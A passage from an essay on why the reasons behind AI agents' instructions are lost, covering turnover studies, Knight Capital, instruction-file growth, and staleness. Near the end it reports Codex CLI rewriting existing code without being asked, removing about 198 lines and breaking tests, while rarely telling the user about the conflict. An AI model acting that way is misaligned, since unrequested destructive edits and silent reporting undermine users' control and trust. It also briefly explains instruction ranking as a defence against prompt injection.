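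The researchers also asked developers whether their projects would be in trouble without the people the algorithm had picked out. Developers agreed for 24 systems, partly agreed for six and disagreed for 27, mostly because they thought somebody else could take over. Some objected to the method because it treats all files as equally important and ignores how old they are. One developer said that with old enough code, even the original author has to start with "essentially fresh eyes".

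The measure has further problems when applied to agents. The 2016 method counts source code but not documentation, so it would probably skip a plain-text instruction file. Authorship is also a weaker sign of understanding when a coding agent writes the file and a person only approves it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how generated code affects estimates of expertise and the truck factor.

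### Projects that outlived their main developers

If Naur was right, few programs should recover once everyone who understood them has left. A 2019 study by Avelino and colleagues of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code, allows a rough test. In 315 of the projects (16%), all the people who made up the truck factor had left, usually within the first two years of development. Of these projects, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that at least one new person took on enough of the code to join the main developers. One new person was enough in 86% of the recoveries.

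*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 mostly smaller projects and found much worse outcomes. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those found a new one. Popularity explains some of the difference, but the definitions probably matter too. The earlier study counted a developer as gone only if somebody else was still contributing at least a year after her last change. The later one seems to have counted anyone inactive for a year, which would include developers of hobby projects that had stopped. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence about software that an organisation still depends on.

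The recoveries are harder to reconcile with Naur's account. In 52% of the surviving projects, the new main developers had all contributed before the old ones left, so they may have learned part of the theory from them. But in 41%, or about 52 projects, the new main developers had all made their first change after the old ones left.

The new main developers may have had more than documents to work from. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 of them, both newcomers and earlier contributors. Seventeen said they had got involved because they were using the software, so they already knew what it was for. Twelve said that friendly and active owners or members had helped them, which suggests that some projects still had somebody to ask. Another project, homebrew-cask, had already lost its main author when the researchers contacted it for the 2016 study. One of its developers attributed the smooth transition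 to thorough documentation and to colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules. Naur would have expected the colleagues to matter most, but we can't tell from this case whether they mattered more than the documentation.

Taken literally, "strictly impossible" is therefore hard to test, and it looks too strong as a guide to what people can do with an abandoned program. But the study measured only whether somebody resumed the work, not whether she recovered the reasons behind the old code. Naur allowed that a revival might produce a new theory that conflicts with parts of the program text. A new theory could be good enough for a volunteer who wants to fix a few bugs. It is riskier for Ruth, who could learn to extend the refund agent competently and still delete the rule about photographs.

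### Turnover and defects

Software companies record faults, so researchers can check whether departures make products worse. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) reviews Audris Mockus's 2010 study of a large switching-software project at the telecoms company Avaya. Customers were more likely to report defects after recent departures from the organisation. New arrivals made no such difference, perhaps because they started with simple tasks. Technical complexity was the main factor in defects, but measures of organisational change explained more than 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

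Avaya's circumstances may have affected Mockus's result. *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015), which applied his model to Google's Chrome browser, points out that layoffs were common at Avaya during his study and that the company was experimenting with outsourcing. The departures may have done more damage than usual because of how they happened, or the defects may have had the same cause as the layoffs.

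*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* found that, in five open-source projects, the more active newcomers from outside were, the lower the quality of the software. An agent's new reviewer may resemble these active newcomers, because a system with one owner has no junior role for her to start in.

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008), one of the largest studies of commercial code, tried to predict which components of Windows Vista would fail in the six months after release. It covered 3,404 components, which together had more than 50 million lines of code, and used eight measures of the organisation behind each one. One measure was the number of engineers who had worked on the component and then left the company. The researchers fitted a statistical model to two thirds of the components, tested it on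 the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

The organisational measures predicted which components were prone to failure better than any of the five sets of technical measures tested. Of the components the organisational model flagged, 86% were prone to failure, and it flagged 84% of all failure-prone components. For a model based on how much the code had changed, the figures were 79% and 80%. A replication on another large software product also found that organisational measures predicted better than measures of code change, but a model based on bugs found before release did better still on that product.

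These results are weaker evidence about turnover than they may seem. Nagappan and colleagues found that all eight measures improved the prediction, but they did not report how much harm departures did on their own. Some of the others measure how many people edited a component and how widely responsibility for it was spread across the company. A component with many former engineers might simply be old and difficult.

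In the same study, an average of 31 engineers worked on each Vista component that had shipped in an earlier version of Windows. Only two of them had worked on that component for Windows Server 2003, the release just before Vista. Another 15 had written code for some earlier version of Windows. Microsoft still finished Vista with so few people who knew a given component, but those two had colleagues who knew the surrounding system, and 61% of Vista's engineers had managers who had written code for earlier versions.

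Averages also hide how unevenly losses arrive. Rigby and colleagues (2016), reviewed in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), borrowed methods that banks use to estimate rare but severe losses. They assumed that the last person to change a line of code is the one who understands it, and counted a file as abandoned once people who had left accounted for at least 90% of it. Avaya's project lost 130 files this way in a typical quarter, but an average of about 800 in the worst 5% of quarters. The researchers also used records of who had worked on which files to suggest possible successors. If only one person on a team understands an AI agent, the team loses that knowledge all at once when the person leaves, and its records may not point to any successor.

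### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

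The system that failed was an order router. For each customer's order (the "parent"), it sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had bought or sold enough shares. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers, where other software could still activate it.

Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, and Power Peg no longer stopped when it should. Nobody retested it afterwards, so nobody noticed the fault, which did no harm for seven years.

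In 2012, before the New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for small investors' orders, Knight wrote code to let its customers take part. The developers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would activate only the new code.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. The flag now activated the new programme on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

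From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received 212 parent orders and, with no working counter, kept sending child orders for each. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

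Senior staff soon saw a large position building in one account. But the monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, so staff had to know it already. Nothing stopped trading automatically when the account exceeded the limit. The account also collected positions from several sources, which made the cause hard to find. While trading continued, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

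The SEC blames the loss on missing controls, not on anyone's departure, and its order doesn't establish whether the people who built Power Peg were still at Knight. A second person checking the installation, a test in 2005, or a rule for handling the e-mails could have prevented the loss. Knight's description of its safeguards was incomplete and partly wrong, so staff had to correct it before they could review the safeguards. The company agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

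Even so, knowledge of the old code would have helped. Somebody who remembered what the flag used to do might have objected to reusing it, or understood at 8:01 why an e-mail about Power Peg was alarming. They would also have had a reason to question the decision to restore the earlier version. Restoring the last version that worked is usually sensible, but it is safe only if nothing that version depends on has changed. Likewise, if Ruth restored an agent's prompt from 2028, she would also restore the old assumptions in it about the payment provider.

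### What carries over to agents

The evidence about people applies fairly well to AI agents, since an engineer who wrote an agent's configuration knows things about its purpose and surroundings that the files don't contain, just as the people who wrote the compiler did. The conventional code around the model, such as its tools and connections to payment systems, can fail exactly as Knight's router did.

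The comparison is less reliable for the instructions themselves. The rules of a programming language determine what each statement in a program does, which allowed investigators to trace millions of orders back to one flag and a counter that somebody had moved seven years earlier. The effect of a sentence in a system prompt depends on the model that reads it and on the rest of the text the model receives, so an engineer can understand every word and still not know what would happen if she removed it. To find out, she has to run the agent with and without the sentence, preferably many times, since its behaviour can vary between runs.

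Retired instructions also behave differently from retired code. Power Peg did nothing until an order activated it, but an obsolete line in a system prompt goes to the model with every task, so it can affect the agent's behaviour as soon as it becomes obsolete. That could help people catch the damage early, or it could lead them to mistake a small, steady error for normal behaviour.

Naur also assumed that the original programmers could explain why each part of their program was there. An agent's author may not be able to, just as the engineers who first made Fogbank could not fully explain their own process. If Ruth reached Ines by phone, Ines could explain why she wrote the midnight rule, but perhaps not why the agent followed "Queue them" and ignored an earlier version of the same instruction.

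## Why the reasons behind an agent's instructions disappear

Ines added the midnight rule to the refund agent's prompt after the payment provider posted several hundred refunds twice. The next morning she still knew why the rule was there, and she could have preserved the reason by writing one more sentence. Researchers who counted such explanations in real projects found that developers usually leave them out.

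### What developers write down

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 Python projects up to August 2024. The prompts were in applications that call a language model, which may or may not have been agents. Of 931 commit messages, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts". The other 62 gave some detail, but seven of them only reported typo or grammar fixes, and others described what had changed without saying why. At most, about one commit in 17 gave a reason for the new wording.

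Developers may not mention the prompt in the commit message because they usually change the prompt along with something else. Tafreshipour and colleagues classed 59.7% of the commits as work on new features, and a developer who writes one message for a whole feature will naturally describe the feature. The classification is rough, since the method they followed is right only about half the time. The reason for a prompt change could also be in a ticket or a review discussion, which the study did not search.

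In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model, including the system prompt and tool descriptions. For the four open-source agents, among them OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, they traced changes in this text through the projects' development records. Only 48% of the changes they examined came with a direct explanation, even though the products are widely used and their records are public.

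Instruction files themselves give few reasons. In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of directives give no reason. Although 82.9% of projects explain at least one directive, only 10.8% ever cite an incident or other evidence. An incident is especially useful to a successor because she can check whether it could happen again. If the midnight rule had named the old payment provider, Ruth could have seen that the rule was obsolete. Language models classified the directives for these figures, and Zarzycki's own blind reading of 60 statements did not cover whether a statement gives a reason.

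*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found far fewer reasons, with a phrase such as "because" or "so that" in only 0.9% of instructions. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. A keyword search misses reasons that are phrased differently, and Chakrabarti split the text into single commands, while Zarzycki's units could run over several lines and include an explanation. By either count, most lines in a typical file are unexplained.

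When developers don't write down the reason for an instruction, usually only one person knows it. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, tracked the edits to 448 files and found that the median file had a single author. On average, the most active contributor made between 88% and 96% of the edits, depending on the type of file. These averages are high partly because 40.4% of the files had only one recorded edit, which gives its author a share of 100%. The edits also came from code changes submitted by AI agents, so the contributor on record may not have thought of the instruction. Still, few of these files had a second person who could explain them.

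### Instructions that never had a clear reason

Some reasons are missing because nobody ever worked them out. Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2025), in *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts*, surveyed 74 software professionals about the prompts they write for tasks such as generating code. More than 85% refined their prompts at least sometimes, largely by trial and error, and 68% stopped when the output was "good enough". Only three mentioned organisation-wide standards, and 34 followed no guidelines. The survey did not cover the standing instructions of deployed agents, but anyone who writes those the same way will know that the fifth wording worked and may not know why the first four failed.

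Other instructions come from software. Zarzycki found that 15.8% of projects' instruction files carry the signature of a command that drafts such files automatically, and that developers created 17.7% in commits marked as AI-assisted. In 36.4% of projects, a later edit was marked the same way. The marks don't show which sentences a model wrote, but some lines in these files must be like line 7 of the refund agent's configuration, which no person wrote.

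A maintainer can't tell from an instruction's wording whether anyone ever needed it, because a line with no reason behind it looks the same as one added after a serious incident. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a line that tells an agent to use a certain function for progress messages. The paper points out that such a line is phrased as a command, although it only records how the code looked when somebody wrote it.

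### Why adding is cheap and deleting is not

Chakrabarti built a mathematical model of what happens to a prompt when its maintainers no longer know the reasons for its instructions. In the model, an agent's tasks have requirements that nobody has fully listed. The maintainer learns about them only when the agent fails, and a failure doesn't show which instruction was responsible. The agent also sometimes fails at things its prompt already covers.

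A maintainer who has just seen a failure can add a line to the agent's prompt in a minute, and it may help at once. Models follow each instruction a little less reliably as the number of instructions grows, but the resulting errors are scattered across all the agent's later work. Nobody can trace a particular mistake, such as a mishandled refund, to the prompt having 40 lines instead of 39.

Deleting a line is risky because instructions can overlap. Suppose the refund agent's prompt had a second line about photographs, telling it to get proof of damage for any goods from outside sellers. Ruth deletes the first line, about order numbers beginning with 7, runs some tests and sees no change, because the second line still makes the agent ask for proof. She restores the first line, deletes the second, and again sees no change. If she concludes that neither line matters and deletes both, the retailer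 starts losing money.

To rule out every such trap, Ruth would have to test every combination of instructions. A prompt with n instructions has 2ⁿ combinations, so eight instructions give 256. The median file in Chakrabarti's data has 39 instructions, which give about 550 billion. If Ruth knows the reason for an instruction, she only has to check whether that reason still applies.

A team can shorten its prompt without running the exponential number of tests a complete audit requires. It can delete one line, run its tests, keep the deletion if nothing got worse, and repeat with the shortened prompt. Ruth's tests would then fail when she tried to remove the second line about photographs, because the first would already be gone. For 39 instructions this takes 39 rounds of testing, each repeated a few times because an agent's behaviour varies. The result may not be the shortest possible prompt,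 but it is shorter and still passes the tests.

However, the tests have to cover whatever each line protects against. Ruth won't think of testing a damaged item from an outside seller unless she knows that the retailer needs a photograph to reclaim the money. So the missing reason causes problems earlier than it does in the model, when somebody has to decide what to test. Without that reason, even a careful team with plenty of computing power can delete a line that matters.

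### The deletion hazard

The model's central quantity is the deletion hazard, h(a), which is the chance that a maintainer deletes an instruction at a given commit if it has survived until then. The age a is the number of commits to the file since somebody added the instruction.

Chakrabarti assumes that a sensible maintainer deletes a line only if two things are true: she can still find out why it is there, and she can see that nobody needs it any more. The chance of the first shrinks by a fixed proportion with every commit, and the fitted model treats the chance of the second as a constant, s. Multiplying the two gives

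h(a) = s × e^(−b × a)

where b is the rate of forgetting. Chakrabarti fitted this curve to the histories of real instruction files, described below, and estimated b at 0.222 and s at 0.072. The chance of recovering a reason therefore halves every 3.1 commits (ln 2 ÷ 0.222).

| Age in commits | Chance of deletion at that commit | Share of instructions still in the file afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94% |
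| 3 | 3.7% | 87% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 75% |
| No limit | Approaches zero | 74.5% |

The last column comes from multiplying the chances of survival, starting at age 1: (1 − 0.058) × (1 − 0.046) × (1 − 0.037) and so on. The hazard shrinks fast enough that the product levels off at 0.745. Maintainers therefore never individually delete 74.5% of the instructions they add.

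This is why the model predicts growth without limit. Suppose a team adds five instructions at every commit. If each instruction had a constant 3% chance of deletion per commit, the file would level off at about 167 instructions, where deletions equal additions. With the fitted curve, the file has about 380 instructions after 100 commits and 750 after 200, and keeps growing by 3.7 per commit. A higher s slows the growth but can't stop it. Even if maintainers would recognise half of all instructions as unnecessary whenever they knew the reasons, about 10% would never be deleted.

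Many of the surviving instructions are presumably still needed, though the model doesn't estimate how many, so the 74.5% is not the share of useless instructions. The figure also leaves out cases where someone deletes most of the file at once, which is how most instructions disappear in real projects.

### What happens in real instruction files

Chakrabarti followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public repositories, using Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' list of projects. Software split each file into individual instructions and matched them from one version to the next, so that light rewording did not count as a deletion. In 50 pairs of versions checked by hand, every match it made was correct, but it missed about 7% of the true matches.

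The number of instructions in a file rose by 226% on average over its life, but a minority of fast-growing files pulls this average up. The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, and while 64.3% of repositories gained instructions, 26.6% lost some. "Grows without bound" therefore fits some files but is a poor description of the typical one, at least over the short histories available so far.

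Maintainers deleted 40,355 instructions (16%) individually or in small groups. Another 84,233 (34%) disappeared in wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. Rewrites account for 67.2% of all disappearances. About half the instructions were still in place when the histories ended.

Rewrites may be so common because a maintainer who starts again doesn't need to understand individual lines or decide whether one, such as the rule about photographs, matters. A typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and nearly a third of rewrites left the file empty. Hardly any came with an explanation. Maintainers mentioned that the file had become too long in only 5.0% of the commit subjects, and in none did they mention that it had stopped working.

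The files then grew again. Chakrabarti compared the ten commits before the first rewrite with the ten after it in 52 files, and found that growth rose from 2.8% to 4.8% per commit. But growth was faster only as a percentage, because the files were now much smaller. The median file gained instructions equal to about 21% of its pre-rewrite total in the ten commits before the rewrite, and about 12% in the ten after.

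Some of the regrowth restored what the rewrite had removed. Among additions that repeated an instruction the file had once contained, 60% brought back one that a rewrite had cut. Teams sometimes delete a rule and later want it back, which is a risk of Naur's advice to start from scratch. The 60% figure doesn't show that teams are more careless in rewrites than in ordinary deletions, because rewrites cause about two thirds of all disappearances.

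### Is it really forgetting?

Chakrabarti found that maintainers delete old instructions less often than new ones, but did not ask them what they remembered. The evidence for forgetting is therefore indirect and depends on ruling out other explanations. Chakrabarti tested four.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements change and instructions become outdated | Maintainers delete old instructions more often | They delete them less often |
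| The project moves on to other concerns | The same, and additions increasingly cover new ground | Additions increasingly resemble what the file already held |
| Poor instructions go early and good ones remain | The hazard falls, but along a different curve | That curve fits worse, though how much worse depends on the method |
| Maintainers have a fixed amount of time for an ever longer file | The number of deletions stays flat as the file grows | Doubling the number of instructions goes with about 67% more deletions |

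The evidence against the first two is weaker than it looks. Instructions may well become outdated with age without maintainers noticing, as we would expect under the forgetting model. The data rule out only the idea that outdated instructions cause the pattern of deletions.

The third explanation is the most serious rival. It requires no forgetting, because old lines would survive simply by being better. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and a negative score is worse than a flat line, the forgetting curve scored 0.815 and the rival curve −0.482 by the main method. By a second method, in the paper's appendix, they scored 0.658 and 0.543. The forgetting curve still fits better, but not by enough to decide between the two explanations.

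Chakrabarti also found that an instruction's author deleted it 1.33 times as often as other people did. This fits the forgetting account, because the author is most likely to remember the reason for the instruction. But people may also feel freer to delete their own lines than a colleague's.

Another possible explanation is that people revise what they have just written. A developer setting up an agent might add a line, see that it doesn't help and remove it two commits later. She would be deleting recent instructions, mostly her own, so the hazard of deletion would fall with an instruction's age even if nobody forgot anything. A half-life of 3.1 commits would fit this explanation well. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that changes to such files typically come one to three days apart, so 3.1 commits can pass in three to nine days, which seems a short time in which to forget why one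 wrote something.

If the half-life does measure forgetting, most reasons are forgotten long before anybody resigns. Turnover then removes the last person who might have reconstructed them. The study can't show how much difference a departure makes, because it did not record who had left a project and it measured age in commits. By that measure, instructions in a file that nobody edits for two years do not age, even if the whole team changes.

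### Written rules in older organisations

Chakrabarti based the model's form on research into written organisational rules, particularly March, Schulz and Zhou's study of how Stanford University created, revised and dropped its rules. James March also developed the computer model of turnover and learning described earlier. The three researchers treated a rule much as a demographer treats a person, with a birth, a lifespan and a risk of death that can depend on age. Chakrabarti added the chance that somebody can still recover the reason behind an instruction.

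Not all the older findings agree with the data on agents. *Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003) starts from a surprising result in studies of written rules. In some settings, the longer an organisation left a rule unchanged, the less likely it was to revise the rule and the more likely it was to abolish it. Schulz built a simulation to explain this, in which an organisation that tolerates somewhat outdated rules puts off small repairs until the rules are beyond repair, and then drops them.

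This can be reconciled with the finding that maintainers delete old instructions less often if wholesale rewrites become more likely the longer a file goes without proper repair. Chakrabarti excluded such rewrites when estimating the deletion hazard, and a rewrite is probably the closest thing in an instruction file to abolishing a neglected rule. Maintainers who rarely correct old lines and then discard the whole file behave much as Schulz's organisations do.

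Instruction files may have less protection against growth than older rulebooks. An earlier study by Schulz, which Chakrabarti cites, found that organisations create new rules more slowly as their existing rules accumulate. Larger instruction files, however, had slightly more additions per commit, about 10% more for each doubling in size. Shanto and colleagues also found that developers added more headings than they removed in all 16 subject categories. Under security, for example, they added 116 and removed 18. A developer can add a line to an agent's instructions in seconds, without the committee meeting a university needs to pass a rule.

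### An experiment with comments

Programmers have long used comments, which the computer ignores, to explain their code to the next programmer. Chakrabarti tested whether comments of this kind would keep prompts from growing. Unlike the field data, this experiment can show cause and effect, although language models filled every role.

Chakrabarti's experiment used IFEval, a public set of writing tasks whose instructions a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly three sentences. Chakrabarti hid the instructions but kept the checks. In each round, one model, the executor, answered a task using the current prompt. The program checked the answer against two of the hidden requirements and reported any failure vaguely. For instance, it might report that the response had the wrong number of sentences without giving the right number. A second model, the maintainer, could then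 add or delete instructions in the prompt but not reword them. The maintainer started every round with no memory of earlier ones, like a team that replaces its entire staff after each change.

In the main condition, the maintainer attached a comment to every instruction. Each comment recorded the failure that had prompted the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, the evidence for the guess, what would prove it wrong, and which guesses earlier maintainers had ruled out. The next maintainer read all the comments, but the program removed them before the executor saw the prompt.

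Chakrabarti ran 184 such tasks for 51 rounds each. Excess size is how much longer the final prompt was than the original hidden instructions, which averaged 2.2 lines.

| What the maintainer saw | Instructions at the end | Excess size | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments from a fixed pool | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Comments by earlier maintainers of the same prompt | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

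Comments removed nearly all the excess from the prompts without making the answers better or worse. The executor met 85.6% of the requirements with the original instructions and 22.2% with an empty prompt. The maintainers closed only about a third of that gap, with or without comments. Evidently, a prompt can be the right length and still contain many wrong instructions.

Shorter runs of 15 rounds, with three repetitions, helped show why comments worked. Maintainers who wrote comments that nobody later read still achieved nearly half of the reduction in prompt size. Having to state a reason seems to have made them more careful about what they added. When maintainers read comments from unrelated tasks, their prompts became just as short as with real comments, but the share of requirements that the answers met was 5.1 percentage points lower. So almost any comment can encourage maintainers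 to delete text, but they need relevant comments to choose the right text to delete.

The content mattered a great deal, since replacing the fixed form with a free narrative cancelled 99.4% of the benefit. In an earlier version of the experiment, maintainers left free-text notes about what they had tried but not how it had turned out. Their successors built on guesses that had already failed, so the prompts ended up longer than with no notes at all. The implications for human handovers are less certain, because people can ask questions and remember more than one round.

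Using a more capable model did not solve the problem. Without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 as maintainer left prompts 1.7 times as long as the original, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5 left them 6.7 times as long. Opus 5 gained the most from comments, which shortened its prompts and raised the share of requirements met by 8.3 percentage points.

### From artificial tasks to real projects

The last experiment used instruction files that the maintainers of 11 real repositories had completely rewritten. Chakrabarti took each file as it stood before the rewrite and had a strong model use the project's earlier history to reconstruct a comment for every instruction. Another model then pruned the file, once with the comments and once without. An executor model attempted 37 real tasks from these projects under each version of the file, and two other models judged how well its work followed the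 instructions.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti describes the result as a 17.7% improvement, which is a relative figure. The absolute gain is 6.6 percentage points over pruning without comments, and only 2.1 points over leaving the file alone. Pruning without comments did more harm than pruning with them did good, so a team that has lost the reasons behind its instructions might reasonably prefer to leave the old file as it is.

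The scoring has a gap that matters for oversight, because the judges checked only the instructions that remained after the project's own rewrite. If the rewrite and the pruning model had both dropped an important rule, the score would not have fallen. Chakrabarti also tested only one pruning step, and ran it once, and the two judges often disagreed about whether an instruction applied to a task.

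The artificial tasks leave out other things that make real maintenance hard. Each task had two or three hidden requirements, which never changed and which the program checked constantly. A maintainer would hardly ever see the value of an instruction that matters twice a year. Chakrabarti notes that the experiment did not cover rarely triggered instructions, changing tasks or upgrades of the executor. The midnight rule was a rarely triggered instruction before the retailer changed provider.

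The study also didn't look at system prompts, where the refund agent's rules are. Paixão and colleagues found that developers of coding agents often don't explain changes to built-in prompts either, but nobody has measured whether the deletion hazard in system prompts falls in the same way. Prompts on a company's private platform may be harder to trace than either kind of public file, especially if the platform keeps no history of changes.

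Comments can also mislead. Programmers often change code without updating the comment beside it, and a wrong reason could persuade a maintainer to delete a line she would otherwise have kept. Even with accurate feedback and a fixed form for the comments, maintainers in 2.6% of the artificial tasks emptied the prompt after deleting a requirement they had already learned. Chakrabarti warns that automatically deleting instructions based on their recorded reasons will remove some whose reasons were real, and advises teams to keep a person involved in deletions and to exclude safety-relevant instructions altogether. Excluding them requires a team to know which instructions are relevant to safety, and Ruth could easily mistake the €180 limit per refund for a matter of convenience.

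## What agents do when their instructions or models go out of date

An instruction can go out of date when the code or business around it changes, and a whole configuration can when the vendor withdraws the model. Researchers have measured both on current systems, mostly coding agents, so this section can rely less on evidence from older fields.

### How many instructions are out of date?

Published figures range from about 2% to 74%, mainly because researchers counted different things.

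Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for instruction files that name functions, scripts or folders the project no longer contains. They took an existing tool for checking READMEs, the introductory pages that developers write for people, and ran it on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. The tool picked out anything that looked like the name of a piece of code, then searched for it in both the current project and the version from when a developer first added the instruction file. A name counted as stale if it appeared only in the earlier version. They found at least one stale name in 23.0% of the repositories.

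The problem is smaller than that figure suggests, since only 230 of 18,048 names (1.27%) had disappeared. The average repository had about 51 names to check, so even a low error rate per name gives many repositories an error. The typical affected repository had just one. When one author checked 50 of the flagged names by hand, 32 were out of date. The tool can also miss names that developers added in later edits, and it can't assess anything that isn't a name, such as the refund agent's midnight rule. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise measure of how common staleness is.

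Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, came closer to measuring an error rate. They checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are, taken from instruction files in 3,346 open-source projects. They could not find 5.3% of the paths, but many of these were examples or text that their software had mistaken for a path. After reviewing a sample by hand, they estimated that 2.2% of the statements were real errors, similar to the rate in READMEs (3.5%). More than half of these errors had been wrong from the start, for instance because a developer described a planned layout that was never built. The other 44% were stale, meaning they had once been correct.

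Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 paths that were correct when written, and about 1% of them went stale per month. Developers fixed 61% of those, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The other 39% were still in the files at the end of the study, typically 59 days after the path stopped existing. At these rates, about one path would go stale in a year in a project with nine of them (the median), with a four in ten chance that nobody fixes it. But this yearly estimate is a long extrapolation, because the researchers could follow the typical path for only 1.7 months.

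*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* gives the highest figure, reporting that nobody edits 73.8% of the AI configuration files in 441 company repositories. The figure comes from *A Few Pages of Markdown* by Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), which found confirmed AI configuration in only 217 of those repositories. That study counted settings and reusable commands as well as instruction files, and its repository histories covered about 14 months, ending in February 2026.

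Zarzycki found nearly the opposite in October 2026, when developers had edited 81.8% of projects' instruction sets at least once. He treated a project's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set, so a change to either counted. Developers had edited 80.0% of the AGENTS.md files and 67.7% of the CLAUDE.md files. His projects were also all popular and active, while some of the company repositories may have belonged to teams that tried an agent once and stopped using it.

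Edits are weak evidence that an instruction file is accurate. An unedited file can still be correct if the project hasn't changed, and an edited file can still contain outdated lines because maintainers mostly add text and seldom delete it. In projects with several instruction files, a developer can also update one and forget another. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections by hand and found different guidance in 16.1%. In Dawarich, an open-source app that records where its users have been, agents that read AGENTS.md check JavaScript formatting with one program, and agents that read CLAUDE.md use another. Some of these differences may be deliberate.

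### Rules that were never true

Ghimire and Damian also examined 184 dependency rules, which state which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day a developer wrote them down. The true share is probably higher, because the checking software had missed violations of 5 of 40 rules that had seemed to hold. Only four rules held at first and were broken later.

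One project's file forbids using MUI, a library of ready-made buttons and menus, and says the team is removing it. The code imported MUI in 132 places when a developer wrote that line, and in 74 by the end of the study. The rule never described the code accurately, but it isn't stale, because it states the team's goal for the code.

When an instruction file and the code disagree, either one may be out of date. If the file names a folder that no longer exists, the file is wrong, but if the code breaks a dependency rule, usually the code hasn't yet been updated to follow the rule.

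### Agents follow the file

For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests and an instruction file that contradicted the code. In one project, every module recorded its progress through Python's logging system, while the file called for plain print statements. The agent had to add a feature, which required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. Each kind of conflict appeared in both directions across the projects, so a model's preference for logging, for example, could not explain the result.

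Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each attempted every project four times, for 320 runs in total. In half of the runs, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, and to point out each conflict in the final reply.

| | Claude Code, no extra sentence | Claude Code, extra sentence | Codex CLI, no extra sentence | Codex CLI, extra sentence |
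|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs whose final reply mentioned a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the stale file. Claude Code nearly always mentioned the conflict and then followed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed the existing modules as the ones that "go against CLAUDE.md". Codex CLI hardly ever mentioned a conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it changed the old code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. A reviewer would learn which instructions to check by reading Claude Code's replies, but with Codex would mostly have to work that out from the changed code.

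Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two kinds of text reach the model. The agent software puts the instruction file in a message that ranks as a user's instruction, while the code arrives later as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Vendors train models to rank instructions above tool output so that attackers can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page or document. A line about print statements therefore still outranks the code after the team has switched to logging. The extra sentence has the same rank as the stale line and addresses this conflict directly, so it can determine whether the agent follows the line or the code.

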